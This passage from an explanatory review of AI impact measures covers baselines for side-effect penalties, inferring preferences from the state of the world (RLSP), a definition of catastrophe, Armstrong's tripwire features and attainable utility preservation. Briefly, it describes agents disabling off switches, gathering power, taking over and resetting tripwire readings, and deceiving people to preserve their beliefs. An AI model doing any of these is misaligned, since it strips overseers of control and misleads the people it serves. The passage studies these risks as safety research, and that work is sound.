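The 2020 paper also argued that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. An agent that breaks the vase while crossing the room cannot put flowers in it later. The method therefore adds a reward for being able to carry out a future task. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

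On its own, this reward leads straight back to interference. A customer who eats the sushi makes every future task that involves the sushi impossible, so the agent gains by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by adding an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents would have reached the goal. In a world without chance, if the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the credit is

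γ^max(n, n′)

With γ = 0.95, if the real agent needs three steps and the reference agent five, the credit is 0.95⁵ = 0.77, the same as doing nothing would earn. If the real agent needs five steps and the reference agent three, the credit is again 0.77, but doing nothing would have earned 0.95³ = 0.86. The agent loses credit by making future tasks harder but gains none by making them easier. A task that requires the sushi earns no credit whatever the agent does, because the customer has eaten it in the reference agent's world.

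In this set-up, an agent is defined as having an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more than doing nothing. The method provably avoids such incentives in a world without chance, because max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, so the agent can never collect more than it would have by following the baseline. In such a world, the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the never-acted baseline.

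They compared it with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of interferences (for the sushi) or side effects per episode. In the coin tests, the agent collects two or three coins and should not leave boxes stuck against walls on the way.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase in the path | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
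| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Neural-network version, with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. The neural-network version, which estimates how hard goals are to reach, could handle that test but still left about one box stuck per episode. The vase in these experiments stood still on the shortest path. None of the tests involved the door or a vase on a belt, so the researchers did not test the new view of offsetting they argued for.

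Chance causes a deeper problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk into the room and knock over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person was going to break the vase, and should not break it itself otherwise. As with the single server that failed after the maintenance job, the agent's impact depends on what would have happened on this occasion, which an average does not show. In a simulation, researchers can replay the episode with the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

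### The car that does nothing

Two of the baselines also require someone to define what counts as the agent doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a car on a winding road crashes if the driver stops steering. With stepwise inaction, both the current state and the baseline lead to a wreck, so a self-driving agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. The never-acted baseline can fail in the same way. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the agent takes over from a human driver on a motorway, the car is already moving in the starting state.

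A better default for a car would be to keep following the road, but engineers would have to work out a default separately for each kind of task. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem for any agent that must act continuously. Comparing against a world where the agent was never switched on is also different from comparing against one where it stands idle, because an idle agent can still affect its surroundings. A delivery robot standing still in a corridor, for example, is in people's way.

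The imagined world without the agent also becomes a less useful comparison as time passes. Krakovna said on AXRP that it drifts further and further from the real world as the agent keeps working. Naiff and Goel warn that offsetting an old change may cause severe harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on it. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent plan a limited number of steps at a time and compare the result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would still have a reason to close the door behind it, but not to undo last year's work. However, the penalty would not cover damage that appears after the period ends.

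Small disturbances can also grow until the two worlds differ in almost every detail. Lindner and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. The agent does nothing if β is high, but if β is low enough to let it act, the penalty may no longer prevent serious damage, because ordinary changes in the weather add as much to it as real harm does. Better prediction can make this worse, since a more capable agent foresees more of the harmless differences.

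### What the model has to store

Each baseline requires the agent to remember different things. Whichever baseline it uses, the agent also needs a way to measure differences from it, which for relative reachability means knowing how to get from any state to any other.

| Baseline | What the model stores | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A copy of the starting state | Nothing further |
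| Never acted | The starting state and the time elapsed, or a simulated state that it updates at every step | What happens without the agent from the start until now |
| Stepwise inaction | The previous state | What happens if the agent stops, for as long as delayed effects may take |

Both kinds of inaction need only a partial model that predicts the results of doing nothing, whereas comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction at the outset requires a complete model, as Vika explains in the discussion of her 2020 post. None of the three memories is enough to distinguish the door from the vase on the belt. The model would also need a record of what the agent did and which results were part of its task.

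### Folding history into the state

Defenders of fact-based representations can again add to the state any information about the past that the penalty requires, and formally this works. Lindner and colleagues define reward as a function of the state alone, and note that one can always extend the state to include the last action. The future-tasks method similarly evaluates pairs of states, the actual one and the reference agent's. Given both, the agent needs no other memory to calculate its penalty.

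Storing each actual state together with the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted squares the number of states, so the 18 states of the room with the box and the vase become 324. Storing much less is often enough. If nothing happens by chance and the agent always starts from the same state, the never-acted world depends only on the time, so a clock can replace the second state. For the intact vase beside the belt, a single fact would be enough, such as "the agent lifted this vase off the belt".

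But the smallest model that predicts perfectly would drop this fact, just as it does not record whether a robot or a cat knocked over a vase. Someone therefore has to make the model keep it.

The simulated state also differs from a log of past events because it describes a world that never existed. The agent can check its prediction of the real room against its camera images, but no observation will correct a mistake about the room in which it never acted. To calculate the simulated state, the agent needs the starting facts, rules for what happens without it, and, where chance matters, some way of knowing which chance events would have happened anyway. The first two fit the view that facts and rules are enough, but the third may be impossible to obtain, even if the state has a place for it.

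The starting point of the history also matters. Vika considers restarting the never-acted baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, and Krakovna told AXRP that restarting after each completed subtask seemed possible but ad hoc. This works well for the vase on the belt. If the baseline restarts after the rescue, it contains an intact vase, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back on the belt. But restarting after the agent opens the front door gives a baseline with an open door, and the agent then has no reason to close it. Whoever chooses when to restart therefore has to know that saving the vase was the purpose of one task and that opening the door was only a step in the other.

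The same choice would arise for a software agent that opens a network port to install a program and creates an account that a customer asked for. Afterwards it should close the port and keep the account. A complete log contains both actions, but the agent can't tell from it which one to undo unless someone has also recorded what the customer wanted.

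## An unbroken vase in a busy room: what the past says about people's wishes

An agent with no record of what people want can sometimes infer it from the state of their surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) note that people have usually been acting in a place before the agent arrives and have arranged it to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a room that someone crosses every day, she has probably been taking care not to knock it over. A robot can infer that she wants the vase intact, even if she forgot to mention it when she asked the robot to go to the door.

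*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) uses the same idea to explain why doing nothing is often a sensible default. If people have already arranged a room as they like it, most changes will make it worse. Impact penalties rest on this assumption too, as Lindner and colleagues point out, but some changes are neutral or welcome. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that has to bring its owner a coffee. To avoid affecting the water and the coffee maker, it might go out and buy the coffee.

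### What an intact vase is worth as evidence

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the resident cares about the vase. Each time she crosses the room, she has a 95% chance of leaving it intact if she cares and a 50% chance if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each crossing that leaves the vase intact multiplies the odds that she cares by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After one such crossing, the odds are 1.9 to 1, a probability of 66%. After ten, they are about 613 to 1, or 99.8%.

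| What the robot finds | Chance of this if she cares | Chance of this if she doesn't | Probability that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, no crossings yet | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Whole after one crossing | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| Whole after ten crossings | 59.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Broken after one crossing | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| Broken after ten crossings | 40.1% | 99.9% | 29% |

The vase is whole in each of the first three rows, but how much an agent can infer from this about people's wishes ranges from nothing to near certainty. A broken vase is also weaker evidence of indifference after ten crossings than after one, because even a careful person is more likely to have had an accident by then.

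In this example, adding the number of crossings to the list of facts would be enough. But a robot that has just arrived has to estimate that number. It also needs the 95% and the 50%, which come from a model of how people behave and how easily vases break.

### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It takes a single observed state, s₀, and looks for the reward that best explains how a person, Alice, could have produced it. The robot must already know how the environment responds to actions and how many steps, T, Alice has been acting for. It also needs her starting state, or at least a probability for each possible one.

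The reward is a weighted sum of features that the researchers chose by hand, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. The algorithm has to find the weights, written θ.

Alice isn't perfect, so the model gives her a probability for each action:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp( Q(s, a; θ) )

Q is roughly the total reward she can expect after taking action a in state s. Given two actions, she picks the one with the higher Q 73% of the time if the difference is 1 point, and 99.3% of the time if it is 5 points.

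The probability of the observed state is then a sum over every past that could have led to it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

There are usually far too many possible pasts to go through individually, so the algorithm works forward one step at a time, adding up the probabilities of all the ways to reach each state. This is feasible only if there are few enough states to list.

To improve its guess at θ, the algorithm calculates how each possible past would change the weights, and averages these changes according to how probable each past is, given s₀ and the current guess. In a world without chance, the change for one past is

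features along that past − features expected if Alice acted on the current θ from the same start

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once, either straight through the vase or around it, and that the routes are otherwise equally good. The initial weight on broken vases is 0, so the model gives her a 50% chance of breaking the vase. The vase is whole, so she must have gone around it. The observed number of broken vases minus the expected number is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the weight moves below zero. On this evidence alone it would keep falling forever, because a stronger dislike of broken vases always makes an intact vase more likely. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a prior that favours small weights. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the weight settles at about −0.4.

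The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one its designer specified:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ × θ_spec

The result depends on λ. In the original room example, walking straight across is worth two points more than following the wall, but breaks the vase 60% of the time. With a weight of −0.4 on a broken vase, the expected loss is 0.24 points, so the robot protects the vase only if 2λ is less than 0.24, which means λ must be below 0.12. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for each method they tested.

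They also tried centring the prior on the specified reward, which worked about equally well. But this assumes that the specified reward is a good first guess at what Alice was pursuing, even though she probably gave the robot a task because she wanted something to change. Another proposal is to separate Alice's own task, such as walking to a different door, from the things she wants left alone. The robot could then ignore her task and keep only her wish for intact vases. Separating the two might require watching several people with different tasks, since most of them would share the wish.

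### Tests in small gridworlds

The researchers compared RLSP with three alternatives: following the specified reward alone, penalising any change from the starting state's features, and relative reachability with a baseline in which the agent does nothing.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for differences | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
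| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far away | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first test, RLSP inferred that Alice dislikes broken vases. It also inferred that she slightly likes carpets, because most paths to her door happened to cross them.

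The second room adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The agent penalized for differences broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, since no particular position helped explain what Alice had done.

In the apple test, the specified reward is zero, and the only clue to the task is a basket holding two apples. The basket was empty when Alice started, so she must have picked them. RLSP inferred that she wants apples in the basket, and the robot kept harvesting apples. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

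The battery test involves a side effect that people want. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and nobody replaces used batteries. Alice started with two batteries and has used one. In the hard version, the specified reward mentions only the door, so the robot has to infer that it should use the last battery to keep the train running. Both penalties count this as damage. RLSP inferred this correctly, but it also inferred that Alice dislikes having batteries, because she would have acted in nearly the same way if she had wanted to get rid of them.

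RLSP failed when the vase was nowhere near Alice's route. She wouldn't have broken it whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was almost no evidence that she did, as in the first row of the vase table. But the vase was on the robot's route, and the robot broke it. The simple penalties protected the vase because they don't require evidence that anyone cares about it.

The robot did better in this room when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then treated every starting position as equally likely, and some of her possible routes passed the vase. The vase's survival was therefore evidence that she wanted it intact, so the robot avoided it. In the other tests, RLSP still produced good behavior without Alice's starting position, though it generally inferred weaker preferences.

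The effect of a wrong guess at T depends on the preference. If the robot assumes that Alice has taken only one or two steps, almost any goal could explain them. If it assumes too many, it still tends to learn what not to do, but it becomes too sure. A robot that assumes ten crossings when there was only one will be 99.8% confident that the resident cares about the vase, instead of 66%. Overestimating T also makes the robot miss tasks Alice wants done. If she has picked two apples and the robot assumes she had 100 steps, it will conclude that she can't want apples very much.

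### Running the simulation backward

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to environments with too many states to list. Deep RLSP, the paper's algorithm, trains one neural network to predict which action led to the present state and another to predict the state before that action. By alternating between the two networks, it simulates backward for up to ten steps. It then simulates forward from the state it reached, with Alice acting on the current estimate of her reward. It compares the features of the two simulations and adjusts the reward weights to bring them closer together. If the backward simulation contains a whole vase and the forward one a broken vase, the weight on broken vases goes down.

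Deep RLSP behaved like the original algorithm in the small gridworlds, using the same handmade features. For simulated robots, it learned its own features. From a single state of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance in a similar way, though it sometimes fell over. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) contrasts this with an earlier method that needed 750 human comparisons of video clips to teach the cheetah to run. But the tasks were different, and the balancing state came from another trained program, not from people arranging the world as they like it.

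Lindner and colleagues also tested a method that ignores the past and simply rewards the agent for staying similar to the observed state. It is the closest thing in these experiments to a bare fact-based representation. The table gives average scores over three runs, with one observed state as input:

| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Similarity to the observed state |
|---|---|---|---|
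| Cheetah runs forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |

Some of these averages are very uncertain, but the simpler method clearly did better at running backward. The cheetah's state includes its joint speeds, so a single state already shows much of how it is moving. The simpler method did not come close to reproducing the balancing skill, and in the battery test it wrongly inferred that batteries should not be used up. One battery is left because Alice made a trade-off, which the robot can recognise only by considering what she gave up and what she got for it.

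Ten steps is very little history for learning how people treat a room. The results got worse with 30 steps, because each backward guess builds on the errors of the previous one. Deep RLSP also needed an accurate simulator of the environment, and when a learned model replaced it, the resulting behaviour failed in the real test environment.

### Breathable air, messy rooms and missing ramps

RLSP can learn only about conditions that people have influenced. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

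The robot also has to know what happens without anyone's effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a vase becomes dusty under almost any preferences Alice might have, so the dust is no sign that she wants the vase dusty. A robot that didn't know dust settles by itself might conclude that she had put it there on purpose. RLSP also treats the observed state as the last step of Alice's activity, so a robot that arrives while she is painting a room could infer that she likes her furniture in the middle of the floor, covered with sheets.

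Other conditions persist although nobody wants them. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, and Lindner and colleagues note that the mess is then poor evidence of how clean he would like it. People also don't constantly re-evaluate what they have, whereas RLSP's Alice weighs her options at every step. Gilboa and Wang (2018), in *Rational Status Quo*, observe that decision makers often stick with a status quo without explicitly reconsidering it, and work out when this could still be rational. In their account, a person keeps the present choice as long as the theory that it is best explains past cases better than any rival theory. So even a reasonable person may keep an arrangement for years and drop it as soon as new evidence favours a rival theory.

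A more serious objection is that the present state may preserve injustice. Suppose a block of flats has stairs but no ramp. By the reasoning that protects the vase, residents who wanted a ramp would have built one. But tenants who use wheelchairs may have lacked the money or permission to build one. The building would then lack a ramp whether or not they wanted it, so its absence reveals nothing about their wishes. A model can reach this conclusion if it includes what each person was able to do. RLSP models only one person, Alice, and Lindner and colleagues expect that a world shaped by many people, each constrained by the others, will require new algorithms.

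A better record of the past doesn't settle whose wishes should count. If the owner left out the ramp deliberately to keep some tenants away, a robot could infer his preference perfectly and help to maintain the exclusion. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* offers no way to decide between his wishes and the tenants'. Comparing the building with an ideal one would show that something is missing, but *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that comparisons with a fixed ideal can overlook how an injustice arose. The building's history is therefore useful to critics of the status quo as well as to a robot designed to preserve it.

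In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls the tendency of inferred rewards to favour the observed state a "status quo bias". He suggests that the robot treat the inferred reward as a starting belief about what a person wants and revise it as they interact. This would help Bob, who can say he wants a clean room, but it would help the tenants only if the robot also listened to them.

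### Catastrophe as the loss of what people have built

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, build the assumption that the present state is good into a definition of catastrophe. They compare an agent's expected performance, V, with two other values, all measured by the designer's true preferences:

- The baseline value, V∅, is the expected value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent.
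- The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with those preferences. To make it unique, they take the one whose probabilities the shortest computer program can describe.

For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥)

An agent at η = 0.5 has erased half the difference between the world as people have arranged it and a world unrelated to their wishes. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only very slightly below the baseline value.

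Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. Reward is highest near one randomly placed cell and lowest near another. Any given cell is as likely to be near the best cell as near the worst, so its average reward is zero. Any path chosen without regard to the two cells' locations also has a value of zero, so the orthogonal value is 0.

But the present state is near the best cell, because people's past actions brought it there. Its expected reward is about 0.41 per step. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, staying there forever would be worth 0.41/(1 − 0.9) = 4.1. At each step, people also have an 80% chance of moving the state one cell closer to the best one, which adds about 3.7. The baseline value is therefore about 7.8, so an agent with an expected performance of 3.9 would have η = 0.5.

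Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks, to argue that losing the whole difference would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. For a world of a billion blocks of 440 types, a 12-symbol formula in the programming language Python makes every arrangement equally likely. The simplest description therefore has at most 12 symbols, which is almost certainly too few to specify a city with fine buildings and parks. So the orthogonal value is probably that of a world in which the players' city is gone. That is still much better than the worst case, since 12 symbols are also too few to specify a city the designer would detest. This part of the argument is informal, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that someone could invent a programming language in which the best city has the shortest description.

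The baseline value is positive because the researchers placed the starting state near the best cell, so the calculation does not show that the real world's present state is good. They note that the baseline value would be negative if the starting state were near the worst cell and human activity made things worse, and that the definition is meaningful only when the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal one. The preferences in the formula are the designer's, so if the designer is content with a building without a ramp, an agent that keeps it that way has done no harm by this definition, even if the tenants object.

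The definition covers breathable air because the baseline value includes good conditions however they arose. Marklund and colleagues cite the oxygen example and explain that the atmosphere suits people because they evolved in it. An agent that used up the oxygen would lose most of the baseline value, although RLSP would have found no sign that anyone wanted the oxygen. But the definition is a tool for analysing agents, and calculating V requires the true preferences that RLSP tries to infer.

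## The Pebblehoarders: whether impact lies in the state of the world

Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophe refers to people's true preferences, which nobody knows how to write down. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had tried to avoid using preferences by describing the world with so many ordinary measurements that an AI could not do anything drastic without changing some of them. Two years later, the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued that any comparison of world states measures the wrong thing, because impact depends on what someone is trying to achieve.

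### Billions of measurements

Armstrong and Levinstein's examples of features include the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. They think it would take millions or even billions of such features to restrain a superintelligent AI. As in Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the AI's reward is its task score minus a weighted penalty for impact, here called R. The task score has an upper limit, so an enormous gain can't offset the penalty for an enormous impact.

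The baseline is a world in which the AI never starts. To make that a real possibility, the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Write X if the signal arrives and ¬X if the gas blocks it. For every possible combination v of readings, the formula compares how likely v is in the two cases and takes the largest difference:

R = maxᵥ | P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X) |

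The formula in Naiff and Goel's review is a later variant that compares the readings themselves instead of their probabilities.

Suppose there are only two features: the vase in the robot's path, and whether the air pressure in Dhaka is high or low, which is a matter of chance. If the robot walks straight across, the probabilities are:

| Vase | Pressure | AI off | AI on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
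| Whole | High | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Whole | Low | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Broken | High | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| Broken | Low | 0% | 30% | 30 points |

R is therefore 0.3. It would be 0.6 if the vase were the only feature, but each additional reading that varies by chance halves it, so ten of them reduce R to about 0.0006. Taken literally, the formula would hardly register a broken vase among billions of features. Adding up the differences and halving the sum gives 0.6 however many irrelevant readings there are, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could work.

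They also have an answer to critics who say that facts are useless without their meaning. A feature can be the signal on a particular wire, so nobody has to define "the Shanghai stock exchange". If the exchange disappears, the wire carries noise or nothing, and the change shows up. The list's designers have to leave out readings that depend directly on whether the AI is running, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. The list works like a tripwire, and it has to catch the AI before the AI takes over the world, because after that the AI could set every reading to whatever value it liked.

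Comparing probabilities helps with effects that nobody can foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly because of them, and Alice beats Bob. They don't want to count this as high impact, because many trifles could have swung such an election. If the AI gave Alice a 50% chance whatever it served, the breakfast adds nothing to R. But if the AI could tell that apricots would decide the vote, its probabilities would shift and the effect would increase R. The formula thus distinguishes deliberate effects from accidental ones, but it also holds a better-informed AI responsible for more.

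A disaster can also leave the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the AI seizes the ballot boxes and decides the election by tossing a coin. Alice's chance is still 50%, so a list that records only the winner shows no impact, although every voter has lost their vote. Someone could add "number of ballots counted" to the list, but they would first have to recognise that votes matter.

The features need a common scale too. In the example of the shifted planetary orbits, which Armstrong himself later supplied, an AI that measured impact by displaced mass might accept human deaths to restore the orbits. Leaving orbits off the list solves this case, but the reason for leaving them off is a fact about people, who care more about staying alive than about where Jupiter will be in a billion years.

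A strict penalty also blocks large effects that people want, such as deflecting an asteroid with a laser. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs. Each calculates one of the two coordinates needed to aim the laser, and each considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks a coordinate, so supplying the correct number has little impact. Both AIs therefore supply their coordinates, and the laser hits. The method fails if the AIs can see each other at work.

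### What the Pebblehoarders lose

TurnTrout starts from the feeling that something is a big deal and tries to explain it. His Pebblehoarders are robots on a distant planet who care about collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into obsidian blocks, which are worthless to them. To a Pebblehoarder who doesn't know that it can make more pebbles, nothing of value is left. To a human, the change is only an odd fact about geology. People would be horrified to learn that someone was torturing humans on the planet Iniron, but a Pebblehoarder would only want to know whether any pebbles were at risk.

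The physical event is the same for both observers, so its physical size cannot explain why they react differently. Some events do matter to almost everyone nearby. An asteroid hitting the Earth would be as bad for a visiting Pebblehoarder as for the humans, because the visitor has to be alive to hoard pebbles, but Pebblehoarders who stayed at home would lose nothing.

TurnTrout explains that people judge an event by how much it changes their attainable utility, or how well they can still achieve their aims. Suppose a tenant drops her keys down a drain an hour before her guests arrive. With the keys, she had a 99% chance of getting into her flat in time. Now she depends on a locksmith, and the chance is 30%. A few grams of metal have moved two metres, but her attainable utility for this aim has fallen from 0.99 to 0.30. TurnTrout lists failing a crucial exam and losing one's sight as other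 events that matter a great deal without changing what objects the world contains.

He adds two arguments against comparing states. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be a huge physical change but would matter to no one. He also predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as good if people forgot what everything was made of. He acknowledges that these arguments rest largely on introspection. They also concern what people feel, so it doesn't automatically follow that an AI should calculate impact the same way.

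Defenders of world states can point out that the tenant's chances depend on where her keys are. Someone who knew the full state, the effects of every action and the tenant's aims could calculate her attainable utility. TurnTrout accepts that an event can matter only if it changes something physically, but he argues that the size of the physical change is the wrong measure of impact. He is clearly right about the keys and the stars. The dispute is therefore more about what to calculate from the state than about whether it contains enough information, and the calculation also requires someone's aims.

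### The attainable utility penalty

The theory explains why people mind some changes more than others. The penalty that Turner developed alongside it, attainable utility preservation (AUP), doesn't calculate people's attainable utility at all. It uses the agent's own ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which need not be goals that anyone has. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, define the agent's reward as

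task reward − λ × Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Take the robot with the box again, treat each route as one action, and give it three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Walk straight across | Walk along the wall |
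|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Reach the window | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Put the box on a shelf | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of changes ÷ 24 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The straight route earns 9 points for the task and the route along the wall earns 7, so the robot takes the wall route once λ is above 8.

The robot incurs the same penalty for getting closer to the window as for getting farther away. As in Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test, penalising gains as well as losses is meant to stop the agent from evading shutdown. It also discourages the agent from gathering power.

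A designer who had to think of the flowers would again have to list everything that could go wrong. The paper's surprising result is that random goals also work. Each one assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. In the 18-state room, if the robot can reach every arrangement and time doesn't matter, the best state for a random goal is worth 18/19 = 0.947 on average. With the vase broken, only nine states remain, and the best of them is worth 9/10 = 0.9 on average. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the average goal's value by about 5%, even though none of the goals is about vases.

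### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues used 30 random goals in five small gridworlds. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person pacing up and down, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
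| AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP without a simulator | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. But the table does not show that goals are a better basis than states, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability, which penalises lost access to states, would also pass all five tests if it compared each action with inaction at that step and counted gains as well as losses. Relative reachability is a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary goal is to reach a particular state. AUP's clearer advantage is that tracking a few dozen goals takes much less computation than tracking every pair of states.

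In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns and nothing for sparing the green ones, which stand for things people want left alone. Random goals over billions of states would take far too long to learn, so they used a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network on 100,000 steps of random play to compress what the agent sees into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large.

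They compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty and with a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value:

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Agent penalised for changed cells, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns, easy | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
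| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually earns nothing |

In the three tasks where the surroundings stay still, the simple penalty on changes to the state protected the green cells about as well as AUP or better, though it earned less reward. It did very badly when the world kept changing by itself. This favours AUP, but the two penalties differ in their baselines as well as in what they measure. The simple penalty compared each state with the starting state, which punishes the agent for changes it didn't cause, while AUP compared each action with inaction. A penalty on changed cells with AUP's baseline might have done much better. The paper's score for side effects also compares states, measuring how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the agent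 had left them alone.

### Whose aims, and in whose terms

John Wentworth raised a difficulty for the theory in a comment on TurnTrout's essay. People's aims concern things in their own models of the world, and some of those things don't exist. Someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. If an AI tries to preserve people's beliefs about how well they can achieve their aims, it can succeed by deceiving them, for example by persuading the believer that the ghosts are happy. If it tries to preserve their actual ability to achieve their aims, nobody can say what that means for ghosts. A reply gives the more ordinary example of a driver heading for a cliff. If he keeps thinking, he will notice the cliff and his estimate of his prospects will fall, so an AI trying to preserve that estimate distracts him.

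TurnTrout conceded that the theory isn't precise enough to serve as an AI's objective, but answered that the penalty only has to stop the AI from getting in people's way on a catastrophic scale. The penalty never refers to what people believe, so it gives the AI no reason to cater to their beliefs.

Issa Rice, who objected that an agent could not calculate impact in this sense without knowing human values and concepts, also said it was unclear what a theory of impact adds once researchers can teach an AI human values. Matthew Barnett replied that measuring impact tolerates more error than learning values. An AI that maximises a slightly wrong set of values may cause a catastrophe, whereas one with a slightly wrong set of auxiliary goals will probably still be careful. TurnTrout agreed, and added that the approach he thought most promising needed no progress on learning values.

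Naiff and Goel support Barnett's side with several arguments:

- An impact measure mainly has to be accurate for small impacts, because it should keep the agent away from large ones.
- Overestimating an impact costs some usefulness but does no damage.
- Proxies are often good enough. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would disrupt so much else that a measure can treat it as a disaster.
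- People agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful.

If two people disagree about how large an impact is, the agent can use the larger estimate. But an agent that always deferred to the most sensitive person might never do anything.

Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure that is both useful and free of human values is probably impossible, and described an example by Armstrong. A robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water was ordinary, nobody minds, but if it was special, its owner has lost something important. A penalty based on random goals can't reflect this difference. If the state distinguishes the two kinds of water, the robot is penalized for losing either, and if it doesn't, the robot gets the same small penalty in both cases. This doesn't trouble Krakovna, because values can enter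 through the description of the world or the weights on different options. She also sees a benefit in keeping values in a separate part of the reward, where people may find them easier to inspect.

Both sides therefore have a point about values. AUP needs much less information about people than a full account of what they want, and the gridworld results confirm that it can be useful without any such information. But those gridworlds contained only crates, people, switches and the like, because a designer had already left out everything that didn't matter.

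### When the description of the world changes

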